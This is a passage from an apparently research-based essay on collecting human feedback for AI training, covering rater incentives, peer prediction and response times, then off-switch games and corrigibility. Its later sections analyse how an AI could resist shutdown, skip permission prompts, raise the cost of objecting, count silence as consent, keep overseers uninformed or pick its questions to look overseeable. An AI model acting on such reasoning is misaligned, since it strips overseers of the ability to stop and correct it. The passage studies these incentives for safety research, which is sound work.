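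The less consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Part of this may come from the scale, since someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. These results are a reason to doubt that inconsistent ratings cancel out, though they don't show that the consistent raters were right.

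### Can numbers make up for carelessness?

A company with millions of users can collect far more quick ratings than careful ones. Suppose a quick rater picks the better of two answers 60% of the time and a careful one 90% of the time. If the quick raters err independently, a majority vote among 41 of them is also right about 90% of the time. The company then has little reason to pay for the careful rater if it gets the quick ratings for free.

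The paid, trained annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built models to predict human preferences, took between ten seconds and five minutes over each comparison. At ten seconds each, 41 votes would take almost seven minutes, longer than the slowest single comparison.

Averaging works for some purposes. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined a dataset in which crowdworkers and experts had compared answers from six AI models. The two groups often disagreed about individual pairs of answers but ranked the six models in the same order. That may be partly because six models are easy to rank. With ten models, the same amount of disagreement would change the ranking 86% of the time.

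The calculation changes if raters share a bias. On a numerical scale, if each rating has an independent error with standard deviation σ and all raters share a bias b, the average of n ratings has

mean squared error = b² + σ²/n

Suppose ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation σ of 20 points and a shared bias b of 5. The root-mean-square error of their average is 20.6 points for one rating, 5.4 for a hundred and 5.0 for ten thousand. One rating from a careful rater with no bias and a standard deviation of 5 would be about as accurate as the average of the ten thousand.

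When raters choose between two answers, adding more raters can make the result less accurate if they share a bias. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several biases that raters tend to share, including a preference for longer answers and for wrong answers that sound fluent. If 60% of raters prefer a fluent wrong answer, a majority vote of 41 raters will choose it about 90% of the time, and a vote of a thousand almost always will. The positive early reactions to GPT-4o could also have reflected a shared bias, in which case a larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident.

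More data may also add little if nobody has checked its quality. *Skywork-Reward-V2* gained almost nothing from 12 million extra preference pairs until the researchers filtered and corrected them.

An AI can instead learn how reliable each rater is, without knowing how much effort each one made. *RE-PO* (2025) estimated the reliability of 227 real annotators and found that most were reliable but a sizeable minority deserved less weight. Accounting for these differences raised one model's win rate on a standard test from 39% to 44%. The gain can be much larger when good raters are scarce. *REALM* (2026) simulated one reliable rater and nine who answered almost at random. A model that weighted all ten equally did little better than chance on one set of questions, while a model that learned each rater's reliability scored 32 percentage points higher.

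A method that infers reliability from agreement between raters will miss a bias they share. If most of them prefer a fluent but wrong answer, a rater who checks the facts will seem unreliable, and the AI will give that rater's feedback less weight.

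## Can payments, rules or friction make feedback more truthful and careful?

Giving feedback less weight can change what users report. Suppose a news assistant asks users what share of their feed should be sport, from 0 to 1. It treats the answers as unreliable, so it sets the share to half the number given. Users who know this will report 0.6 if they want 0.3. Those who want 0.5 or more will all report 1, so the assistant can't tell them apart.

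If the shares users want are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the half who want more than 0.5 will report 1 and get 0.5, although they want 0.75 on average. Those who want less than 0.5 cancel the discount by doubling their ratings. The discount works as intended only on users who don't know about it, who might ask for 0.3 and get 0.15.

Pulling ratings towards the middle of the scale has a similar effect. If the assistant uses the average of the rating and 0.5, everyone who wants less than 0.25 will report 0, and everyone who wants more than 0.75 will report 1.

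Unlike the programmers who each wanted their own bugs fixed first, these users have the same goal as the assistant, which is the right amount of sport. If the assistant took their ratings at face value, they would do best to answer honestly.

Weighting feedback by the effort it takes creates a similar incentive. If a written complaint counts ten times as much as a thumbs-down, people have a reason to write complaints about small faults, so a complaint becomes weaker evidence of a large fault.

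### Do people adapt their feedback?

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with a music player they had built. They analysed the behaviour of 657 people, who all heard randomly chosen songs. After a warm-up session, the researchers told some people that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing.

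People in the first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as people in the second. Those who expected personal recommendations at the end also behaved differently on almost every measure from those who didn't.

People who learn that likes affect their recommendations have a good reason to like more of the songs they enjoy, so the extra clicks may be truthful. The follow-up survey is better evidence that people mislead algorithms, although it relies on self-reports. Nearly half of respondents said they try to steer the platforms they use. Some ignore things they like to avoid getting too much of them, and some keep separate accounts for different moods.

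Users can also steer a chatbot in ways its makers never wanted. Fickinger and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from conversations there. In less than a day, pranksters got it to mix racist comments into its posts by sending it large numbers of extreme messages.

### Taking the median instead of the mean

When several people share an AI, the way it combines their ratings affects whether they can gain by exaggerating. Suppose three people share a news screen and want the share of sport to be 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. If all three report honestly and the AI takes the mean, it chooses 0.43. By reporting 1 instead, the third person can raise the mean to 0.57, much closer to the 0.6 they want. The first person then has a reason to report 0, which brings the mean down to 0.5.

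If the AI uses the median, it chooses 0.5 straight away. The third person gains nothing by reporting 1, because the middle rating is still 0.5. Reporting less than 0.5 would move the result further from what they want. Both methods end at 0.5 in this example, but with the median all three ratings are honest, so the AI also learns what each person wants.

Chatbot training is more complicated, because answers differ in many ways at once. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies a model in which several raters compare pairs of answers. Each rater gives their own weights to features such as detail and warmth, and values an answer by the weighted sum of its features. The AI estimates the raters' weights from their comparisons and looks for the behaviour they value most on average. A rater can cheat by making comparisons as if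 their weights were different.

A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by doing this. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two existing methods aren't. The table restates one of their examples in terms of detail and warmth. The first rater cares only about detail and the second only about warmth. Answer A has 0.5 of each, and answer B has 0.75 of detail and no warmth.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
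|---|---|---|
| First rater, honest | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second rater, honest | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Total if both are honest** | **1** | **0.75** |
| First rater, pretending to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| **Total after the first rater's lie** | **0.5** | **0.75** |

If both raters are honest, the AI chooses A. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth, the AI chooses B, which raises that rater's value from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the true total from 1 to 0.75.

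One dishonest rater can do far more damage than this. Suppose one rater very slightly prefers B to A, and every other rater prefers A by a wider margin. B is also full of emoji, which none of them care about. If the first rater reports the strongest liking for emoji that the method allows, B can win. The group then loses almost all the value it could have had, for almost no gain to that rater.

Making a method completely strategyproof also limits how well it can serve the raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, no such method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable value. For example, always obeying the same rater is strategyproof. But if that rater slightly prefers A to B, while nine others love B and get nothing from A, the method chooses A and satisfies one person, when B would have satisfied all ten almost completely.

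They propose a compromise based on the median:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from their comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median weight for each feature across the raters.
3. Choose the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians within the margins of error.

A rater can still gain slightly by lying, because estimation errors can change a median. The most a rater can gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons each rater makes, so halving that gain takes four times as many comparisons. The guarantee also requires that the AI can vary each feature independently. If warmer answers were always longer, for example, a rater might still gain by lying about warmth.

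The loss in quality has two parts. One comes from using a median when the aim is to maximise the average, and it shrinks as the number of raters grows. The other comes from estimation error, and its upper limit grows in proportion to the number of raters. If the number of raters doubles, each must therefore make four times as many comparisons to keep that limit the same, even if they all want the same thing.

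Adding raters brings the median closer to the average only if preferences aren't lopsided. Suppose 60% of raters slightly dislike a feature (a weight of −0.1) and 40% need it badly (+1). The average weight is +0.34, but the median is −0.1 however many raters there are. Using the median makes exaggeration less effective, but it also prevents people whose preferences really are strong from making that strength count.

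Raters also have less reason to lie when they experience the results of what they ask for, like the people who took turns operating a shared robot. Fickinger and colleagues calculated the effect for three people voting on three options. If voters cared only about the robot's final choice, a voter could gain by lying under one-third of the possible preferences. That fell to one-ninth if voters also experienced the option they demonstrated and cared about it as much as the robot's choice.

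### Paying for care

None of these rules gives raters much reason to read the answers. The median may give them even less reason, because a single rating seldom changes it. A company that hires raters can pay them to be careful, but it can't see how much care they take.

A company that collects feedback from raters faces what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (the company) has to motivate an agent (the rater) whose effort it can't observe. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan model raters as choosing both how much effort to make and whether to tell the truth. They also propose a payment scheme based on agreement between raters, but say only that they hope to prove it has the properties they want.

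The simplest solution is to hide test questions with known answers among the real ones and pay a bonus for each correct answer. Being careful is worthwhile for the rater if

bonus > cost of care / (share of questions that are tests × gain in accuracy from care)

Suppose reading a pair of answers carefully takes time worth 10 cents to the rater, one question in ten is a test, and care raises accuracy on tests from 50% to 95%. To make careful reading worthwhile, the bonus for each correct test answer must exceed $0.10 / (0.1 × 0.45), or about $2.22. This method works only if raters can't recognise the tests, and only for questions that have right answers, which many questions about which answer is better don't.

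In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how to check raters when there are no right answers to compare against. In their model, a rater judges some comparisons carefully and answers the rest at random. Companies often compare raters' answers with an expert's, but a careful rater may disagree with the expert because their tastes differ. Liu and colleagues suggest checking whether raters give the same answer when they see a question again.

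Suppose a careful rater agrees with the expert 70% of the time and with their own earlier answer 90% of the time. The table shows the result each check would give.

| Share of comparisons the rater judges carefully | Agreement with the expert | Agreement with their own earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Half | 60% | 60% |
| All | 70% | 90% |

Checking for consistency is much better at telling fully careful raters from half-careful ones, but no better at telling half-careful raters from those who always guess. It can also miss carelessness that isn't random. A rater who always picks the longer answer would score 100%, and one with no settled preference, which Ghafouri and colleagues think is common, could pass by remembering their earlier choice.

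Liu and colleagues also compared paying raters a fixed bonus for scoring above a threshold with paying them an amount that rises steadily with the score. For each method, they measured how much worse the company does than if it could see the rater's care directly. When the number of checked answers rises from 100 to 1,000, this shortfall falls to about a tenth with steadily rising pay, but only to about a quarter with a fixed bonus. They proved that no other contract improves faster than steadily rising pay. The fixed bonus probably improves more slowly because a rater who is comfortably above the threshold gains nothing by being more careful.

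### Paying raters to agree with one another

Peer prediction pays raters according to how their answers relate to other raters' answers, so the company doesn't need to know the right ones. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a version for comparisons. Suppose there are three answers, A, B and C, and three raters:

- Alice says whether A is better than B.
- Bob says whether C is better than B.
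- Chad says whether C is better than A.

Alice earns a dollar if her yes or no matches Bob's but not Chad's, and loses a dollar if it matches Chad's but not Bob's. Otherwise she gets nothing. (The company can add a fixed fee so that nobody ends up owing money.)

If Alice thinks A is better than B, she has reason to think that A is good and B is bad. C then probably beats B and loses to A, so she should expect Bob to say yes and Chad to say no. Her best choice is therefore to say yes, which is her truthful answer.

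Suppose all rankings of the three answers are equally likely and each rater judges correctly 80% of the time. When Alice thinks A is better, Bob says yes 56% of the time and Chad says yes 44% of the time, so she earns 12 cents on average by telling the truth. The table compares this with other ways of answering.

| How the raters answer | Alice's average pay |
|---|---|
| All three read carefully and tell the truth | 12 cents |
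| Alice says the opposite of what she thinks, and the others tell the truth | −12 cents |
| Alice reads carefully, and the others flip coins | 0 |
| All three say that the longer answer is better | 33 cents |
| Alice reads carefully, and the others choose by length, which is unrelated to quality | 0 |

Chen and colleagues proved that telling the truth is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy pays more. However, people earn just as much if everyone says the opposite of what they think. In tests on existing data about people's tastes in sushi and music, the payments rewarded telling the truth more than misreporting.

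The guarantee doesn't cover raters who choose by length, because it assumes that raters know nothing about the answers except their own judgement of which is better. Choosing by length takes almost no effort and pays nearly three times as much as careful reading, because people seldom disagree about which answer is longer. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) raises this objection to peer prediction in general. Raters can coordinate on features that are easy to see but uninformative about quality. Since many raters already prefer longer answers, they might coordinate on length without discussing it.

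Peer prediction can also fail if raters want something other than the highest average pay. A rater who needs to reach a monthly bonus, or who dislikes risk, might prefer a strategy with lower but steadier pay. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed that telling the truth should give the rater at least as good a chance of reaching any level of pay as any other strategy. They found that no existing method met this stricter standard without strong assumptions, and designed one that does for yes-or-no questions.

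Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* that a simpler scheme meets the same standard for rankings. Each rater ranks several items and earns more for every pair that a randomly chosen peer puts in the same order. Paying for agreement usually encourages people to hide minority opinions. If most reviewers accept nearly every paper, for example, a reviewer who thinks a paper is weak will still earn more by accepting it. Rankings avoid this problem if the items seem equally promising before anyone reads them, because a rater's honest opinion is then the best guide to how a peer will rank them.

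That condition is unlikely to hold for controversial questions. Suppose two answers take opposite sides on abortion, and a rater knows that 70% of the other raters favour the first side. Choosing the first answer will match a random peer 70% of the time, whatever the rater believes. Paying for agreement would then suppress disagreement that matters for training an AI to serve many people.

### Making feedback harder to give

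An ordeal is a burden, such as a queue or a long form, that puts off people who don't care much about the result. For example, a company might make users fill in a ten-minute form to report a fault in its AI, so that they report only faults that matter.

A ten-minute feedback form screens out minor complaints if ten minutes is worth the same to everyone. But suppose it is worth $2 to a retired user and $8 to a nurse between shifts. The retired user will report a fault that costs them $3, while the nurse won't report one that costs $7, so the AI will learn to fix the smaller problem. The form screens people by how much they care relative to how busy they are, which is unfair to anyone short of time.

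Charging money instead would be unfair to people with less of it. Fickinger and colleagues make this point about voting systems that let people pay more to express a stronger preference. Willingness to pay is a poor measure of how much people care when some are richer than others.

Ordeals such as long forms or waiting periods don't make people honest, because lying on a form takes as long as answering truthfully. The people most willing to fill it in may be those with an agenda, and anyone who automates it avoids the effort. A waiting period doesn't make people read more carefully, since they can wait without reading.

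Friction is more useful if the effort itself involves judging. Before deleting files, a coding agent could ask the programmer which of three folders it is about to delete. Someone who hadn't read the request would often get it wrong. Answering would take longer than clicking "approve", but the benefit would come from checking whether the programmer understood the request.

A company can also limit strong feedback without wasting anyone's time. It could give each user ten "urgent" labels a month, so that using one on a trivial fault leaves fewer for serious ones. This limit would burden busy people no more than anyone else. The company would learn which faults matter most to each user, but not whether one user's urgent fault is worse than another's, because everybody gets ten.

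### How long people take to choose

Response time can reveal how strongly people feel without asking anything more of them, because people usually choose faster when they have a strong preference. Psychologists often describe this with the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence for one option or the other builds up until it reaches a threshold and the person decides.

If v is the difference in value between the options and b is the threshold, the model gives

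P(chooses the better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv))

average response time = (b / v) × tanh(bv)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as bv grows. With b = 1, someone with a preference of v = 2 chooses the better option 98% of the time, and someone with v = 4 does so almost always. Their choices look nearly the same, but the second person takes only about half as long. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) likewise found that response times add information to choices when preferences are strong.

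Response times can also help when a minority has much stronger preferences than the majority. Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer X with a strength of 0.5 and 20% prefer answer Y with a strength of 4. X wins about 58% of the comparisons, but the average preference favours Y by 0.4. The raters who choose Y take about a third less time on average, which suggests that some of them feel strongly.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to recover the average preference from choices and response times, even if every rater is anonymous and makes only one choice. On simulated data and data from an experiment about choices over time, it did as well as a method that was given the threshold, which is how much evidence a rater needs before choosing. A method that used only choices remained biased however much data it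 had. The main version assumes that everyone has the same threshold, so a naturally cautious rater would seem to have weak preferences.

Response times have been less useful for judging chatbot answers. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) used them to rank each rater's comparisons from strongest preference to weakest. With simulated response times, the method matched standard training with 61–83% of the data. But it performed poorly with real response times from 227 crowdworkers. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect this was because the workers also had to explain their choices and answer other questions, which lengthened the recorded times.

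Agreement between raters was a better guide to the strength of a preference than the raters' own reports. Using agreement raised the score on a separate test by 3 percentage points, while asking raters whether their preference was slight or clear raised it by only 0.6 points, which could be chance. However, measuring agreement required four people per comparison.

A quick answer may also mean that the rater didn't read anything. Response time is reliable only while people have no reason to manipulate it. If raters learned that quick answers counted for more, anyone who wanted more influence could click faster. Cen and colleagues similarly found that the way listening time varied from song to song depended on what people believed the algorithm was tracking.

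### Which tools buy honesty, and which buy care?

| Tool | Does it encourage honesty? | Does it encourage care? |
|---|---|---|
| Median instead of mean | Yes, if the AI can vary each feature independently | No |
| Raters live with what they ask for | Often | Probably, if the result matters to them |
| Hidden test questions | Only on questions like the tests | Yes, if raters can't recognise them |
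| Checks for self-consistency | No | Partly, but they miss consistent shortcuts |
| Peer prediction | Yes, if nobody knows in advance what most raters will say | Only if raters have no easier way to agree |
| Forms, fees and delays | No | No |
| Response time | No | No, but it can reveal the strength of a preference |

Like fines for false tax returns, the tools that work make lying or carelessness expensive without charging honest, careful raters.

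For hired raters, the best combination is probably hidden tests for questions that have right answers and a median for questions of taste. The tests have to give raters a reason to be careful, because the median doesn't. Most people who correct a coding agent are customers, and nobody pays them to be careful. The results already affect them, so making requests easier to judge will probably help them more than making feedback harder to send.

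## Could an AI use the cost of feedback as a reason to discount or steer oversight?

A person who has to cross a room to stop a robot will sometimes let a slightly harmful plan run. A robot that shares the person's aims has a reason to make stopping easier, but one with other aims may get more done while stopping is hard. Even a robot with the right aims might decide that the person's judgement isn't worth waiting for.

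### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied when a robot has a reason to let a person switch it off. The robot wants to maximise the person's payoff but is unsure how much its plan is worth to them. The person knows this value, U. The robot moves first and has three options:

- Act at once, without giving the person a chance to object. This yields U.
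- Propose the plan and wait. The person then lets it run, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.
- Switch itself off. This yields 0.

Disabling the off switch counts as acting at once.

A rational person stops the plan whenever U is below 0, so waiting yields U or 0, whichever is larger. Waiting can't do worse than the other two options, and it does better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 90% chance of being worth +10 and a 10% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once yields 7 on average. Waiting yields 9 on average, because the person would stop the plan if it were worth −20.

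Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. The person's choice is useful to the robot because it depends on U. A lightning strike that cut the power would not be useful, because lightning is as likely to interrupt a good plan as a bad one.

### When the person makes mistakes

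Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board shouldn't give the toddler a way to switch it off. The car has a clear task, and the toddler couldn't recognise a driving fault.

For a person who makes random mistakes, and a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, they show that

gain from waiting = s² × R − |m| × P(person overrules the robot)

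R measures how steeply the person's chance of letting a plan run rises with the plan's value. The last term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled its best guess at random. If the person chooses at random, R is zero and the robot shouldn't wait. If the robot is certain of U, s is zero and it shouldn't wait for anyone who might overrule it.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and mistakes. Their calculation implies that acting at once beats waiting if

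P(good) × P(stop if good) × average gain > P(bad) × P(stop if bad) × average loss

The left side is the value that mistaken stops would destroy, and the right side is the harm that justified stops would prevent. Suppose a safe trip is worth +10, and driving on has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an accident worth −1,000.

| Who has the switch | Bad plans stopped | Good plans stopped | Value destroyed | Harm prevented | Better choice for the car |
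|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive adult | 90% | 1% | 0.1 | 0.9 | Wait |
| Toddler | 50% | 50% | 5.0 | 0.5 | Act |

The same rule can give a coding agent a reason to skip permission prompts. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that 1% of commands are dangerous and that people refuse 13.6% of those and 3% of the rest. Asking is then worthwhile only if dangerous commands do, on average, at least 22 times as much harm as safe ones do good. Deleting a database is easily harmful enough, but many smaller risks aren't.

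Wängberg and colleagues fit mistakes into game theory by treating an error-prone person as someone who sometimes wants the opposite of what is good for them. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) call this unrealistic in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. The assumption doesn't change the arithmetic, though, because with only two options every mistake means choosing the worse one.

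A person can also stop a good plan without making a mistake if the robot knows something they don't. In the earlier warehouse example, the operator couldn't see whether the shelf bracket was sound. If she put the chance of a bad bracket at 40% instead of 30%, the grasp would seem worth −78 to her and she would halt it. A robot that could see the bracket was sound would expect 430 from acting and 0 from waiting. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes it as a general finding about off-switch games that private information can lead even an aligned AI to resist shutdown.

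The robot could tell the operator about the bracket, if it has a way to do so and she has reason to believe it, but knowing more might not earn her more deference. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) constructs a case in which giving the person strictly more information makes the AI wait for them less often, even when both follow the best joint plan.

### When stopping the robot has a cost

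Neither version of the game includes the cost of pressing the switch. The calculation that follows is an extension of the game, not a result from either paper. With a sending cost of c, a person who never makes mistakes stops only plans worth less than −c. Waiting therefore beats acting at once by

average of max(−U − c, 0)

The table shows what each option yields on average when U has a standard deviation of 1. The best option in each row is in bold.

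| Mean of U | Sending cost c | Act at once | Switch itself off | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0.40** |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **0.08** |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | **0.20** |
| −0.5 | 1 | −0.50 | **0** | −0.30 |

When the mean is 0, a cost of 1 removes about four-fifths of the robot's reason to wait, even though the person's judgement is still perfect. In the last row, the robot does best to drop the plan, because waiting would leave the person to either put up with harm or bear the cost of preventing it. Dropping the plan spares the person that choice, but the robot then never learns which plans the person would have liked, and 31% of plans like this one are good.

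A cost for every question can make acting at once better than waiting for a perfect judge, but the cost of stopping can't do so by itself, because the person incurs it only when stopping is worthwhile. If reading each proposal costs the person 0.1, the robot in the first row should still ask, because asking gains 0.40, but the robot in the second row should act at once, because asking gains only 0.08. Benavoli and colleagues, who include a cost for every question in their model, conclude that people who want to keep their role as supervisors shouldn't penalise messages.

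In the game, skipping a question and disabling the switch are the same move, but a real AI can do one without the other. An agent that wants to save a programmer's time can stop asking about routine commands and still leave the stop button working. It also has a reason to make the button easier to use, because waiting is more valuable when the programmer can respond with less effort.

### Justified and strategic discounting

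An AI that gives less weight to careless feedback may be drawing the right conclusion from it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always follows orders with one that uses them to work out what its owner wants. If the owner sometimes gives orders that don't serve their own aims, the ideal version of the second robot does better on average. In simulations with ten possible actions, a simpler version also did better than the obedient robot. It disobeyed more often as it learned, until it followed only the orders that really were best.

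That result assumes the robot can represent everything its owner cares about. Suppose a kitchen robot can represent price and flavour but not allergies. To avoid nuts, its owner orders a soup that is more expensive and blander than the alternative. No preference about price and flavour would explain this order, so the robot treats it as a mistake. In the simulations, robots that lacked relevant features disobeyed too often, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features made robots more obedient than necessary, which did much less damage.

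Milli and colleagues suggest how a robot could notice that its model is incomplete. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it would have chosen to follow each one if it had received no other orders. A robot with a complete model nearly always would. If the robot often wouldn't, its model probably leaves out something its owner cares about, and it should keep obeying.

They also found that a robot's assumption about its owner's rationality matters more if the robot has strong prior beliefs. If it assumes the owner chooses almost at random, its prior beliefs outweigh the owner's orders. An AI could therefore justify almost any disobedience by deciding the person was careless.

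Discounting is strategic if the AI gives feedback less weight to serve its own aims. Suppose an agent values every finished plan at 1, whatever the plan is worth to the programmer. In the first two rows of the cost table, raising the cost of stopping from 0 to 1 increases the share of plans the agent finishes from 50% to 84%. The agent gains 0.34 per plan, and the programmer loses 0.32.

Overseers could look for strategic discounting by comparing the weight an AI gives to feedback with how often that feedback turned out to be right. An AI that ignores a programmer's objections as careless, but accepts the same programmer's equally careless approvals, needs to justify the difference. The comparison has to measure the accuracy of stops and approvals separately, because earlier examples showed that a stop can be much stronger evidence than an approval from the same person.

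### How an AI could gain from weaker oversight

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) analyses an AI that believes overseers can neither improve its goal nor catch its mistakes. Suppose it expects to gain 100 from finishing a project, with a 10% chance that somebody will stop it and make it lose 60. It loses 6 on average to oversight, so it would gain 3 if stops became half as common. The AI would benefit from fewer stops whatever the project is, as long as being stopped would set it back. If each stop also saved the AI from a mistake that would have lost it 80, it would instead gain 2 on average by keeping oversight.

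The AI can make stops rarer without removing the stop button. It gains if objecting takes more time, if people come to depend on its work, or if it can present their silence as consent. In the example with finished plans, counting silence as approval would make approval appear to rise from 50% to 84% while the programmer became worse off. Clark argues that even an AI that aimed to improve human welfare might do this, unless it also valued people's informed control.

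The incentive has a limit. If the chance of a stop is already only 1%, removing it would gain the AI just 0.6, which may not be worth the effort. Clark advises keeping the veto "cheap to pay and expensive to evade".

An AI may also gain by telling people less. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* draws on an economic model that separates the right to decide from the information needed to use that right. In the model, an employee has less reason to investigate a project if a well-informed boss is likely to overrule them. A boss who stays uninformed can therefore get the employee to investigate more, but gives up most of their control. An AI that wanted to avoid being overruled would prefer its overseers to stay uninformed.

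Training can create similar incentives even if the AI doesn't plan. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point for each room it finishes, and people stop it in half the meeting rooms because of the noise. If it loses the point whenever they stop it, it learns that a meeting room is worth half as much as any other room. It would be fine for the robot to learn to avoid meetings, but it may instead learn to avoid people who might stop it.

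Safe interruptibility is one way to prevent this. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Orseau and Armstrong showed in 2016 that some learning methods can reach the best behaviour for a given reward as if nobody had ever interrupted, provided there are limits on how often interruptions occur. These methods estimate what the best actions would earn, even if the robot is stopped from taking them. The cleaning robot would then value a meeting room at a full point and have no reason to avoid being stopped.

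But it also wouldn't learn that the noise bothers people. To learn that, it would need a separate estimate of what people want, which the stop could change without taking a point from the robot. The robot would then have a reason to avoid making noise and no extra reason to avoid being stopped.

### Could an AI show its alignment by asking for oversight?

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, reverses Spence's idea. In its version, an AI signals its alignment by asking for human input, and the cost is the risk that a person will overrule it.

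Suppose a well-aligned AI loses 1 on average by asking for input, because people seldom change its decisions by much, and a badly aligned AI loses 10. If people give AIs that ask extra freedom worth 5 to the AI, only the well-aligned one gains by asking. The signal works as long as the extra freedom is worth between 1 and 10. If it is worth more than 10, both kinds of AI will ask. An AI that expected people to put it in charge of something important might accept a lot of overruling beforehand.

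Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield themselves point out that the badly aligned AI can also choose its questions. Suppose it takes 100 actions and would disagree with people about ten of them. It can ask about the other 90, lose almost nothing, and seem more open to oversight than an honest AI that asks about 50. They suggest that a better design would account for what the AI asks about as well as how often.

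People could instead choose the questions at random. A sample of 20 of the 100 actions would include at least one of the disputed ten about 90% of the time. But this would be an ordinary audit, in which the AI's willingness to ask is no longer the signal.

Both methods depend on careful overseers. The Claude Code testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If people overruled the actions they should at that rate, the badly aligned AI's cost of asking would fall from 10 to about 1.4. It would then ask too, so people could no longer tell it from a well-aligned AI by whether it asks.

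### What happens as the AI becomes more confident?

The off-switch result depends on the robot's uncertainty, which shrinks as the robot learns. Suppose the robot expects its plan to be worth 1, and the person makes the wrong choice 1% of the time, however much is at stake.

| Standard deviation of U | Sending cost c | Harm that justified stops prevent | Value that mistaken stops destroy | Better choice for the robot |
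|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.082 | 0.011 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Act |
| 1 | 1 | 0.008 | 0.020 | Act |

Both columns include the cost of stopping. The robot stops waiting for someone who is right 99% of the time if its uncertainty is halved or if the sending cost is 1.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. *Problem of Fully Updated Deference* argues that an AI unsure what people want would do even better to find out by observing them. Once it had learned all it could, it would have no reason to defer. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the problem as part of a dispute between MIRI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the Berkeley group behind assistance games.

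Little is lost when an AI stops deferring if it has learned people's wishes correctly. The danger is an AI that is confident and wrong, like the kitchen robot that didn't know about allergies. Some methods make AIs overconfident from the start. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a person's values from 30 error-prone comparisons. The robot never deferred when it kept only its best guess of those values.

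Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that is too uncertain creates less value for its owner, and that the loss grows with the number of actions available to it. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making an AI as uncertain as possible. The researchers recommend that an AI be exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants. They also acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

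Other critics question the assumptions behind the game. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the result applies only to an AI already trying to maximise a person's payoff, and building one is an unsolved problem. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an AI might not value learning at all, or might doubt that deferring to people would teach it their actual preferences.

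Thorstad (2026) is more optimistic in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. He argues that a request to shut down is itself a credible signal that continuing could be catastrophic, especially if people can say how worried they are. So an AI that would rather keep running could prefer to stop once someone asked, just as his dog prefers to keep an object it has picked up until he tells it to drop it.

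How reassuring this is depends on how confident the AI was in its plan before the request. Suppose a plan is worth +1 if it goes well and −1,000 if it ends in catastrophe, and the person would stop 90% of catastrophic plans and 1% of harmless ones. If the AI thought the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 10,000, a stop request would raise it to about 0.9%, and stopping would be clearly better. If the AI thought the chance was one in a million, the request would raise it to only 0.009%, and the AI would expect carrying on to be better.

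### Stop commands that bind whatever they reveal

Designers can avoid this calculation by making an AI obey a stop command regardless of what the command reveals about the AI's plan. The AI then obeys whether or not the command was costly to send, and however confident the AI is.

Benavoli and colleagues explain that a bonus for obeying isn't enough. If obeying earns 100 and each task is worth 10, the AI will stop when it has five tasks left, but not when it has eleven. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because every plan that earned it would have the same infinite value and the AI couldn't choose between them.

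Benavoli and colleagues propose a lexicographic rule, under which the AI first compares options by whether they comply with the person's current instruction to stop or keep running. It considers the value of its tasks only to choose between options that comply equally well. The rule also gives the AI no reason to shut itself down when nobody has asked. They recommend building the rule in because an AI might learn the wrong lesson from people's choices. For example, if the data didn't record when people had asked for a shutdown, the AI might learn that they always want one or never do.

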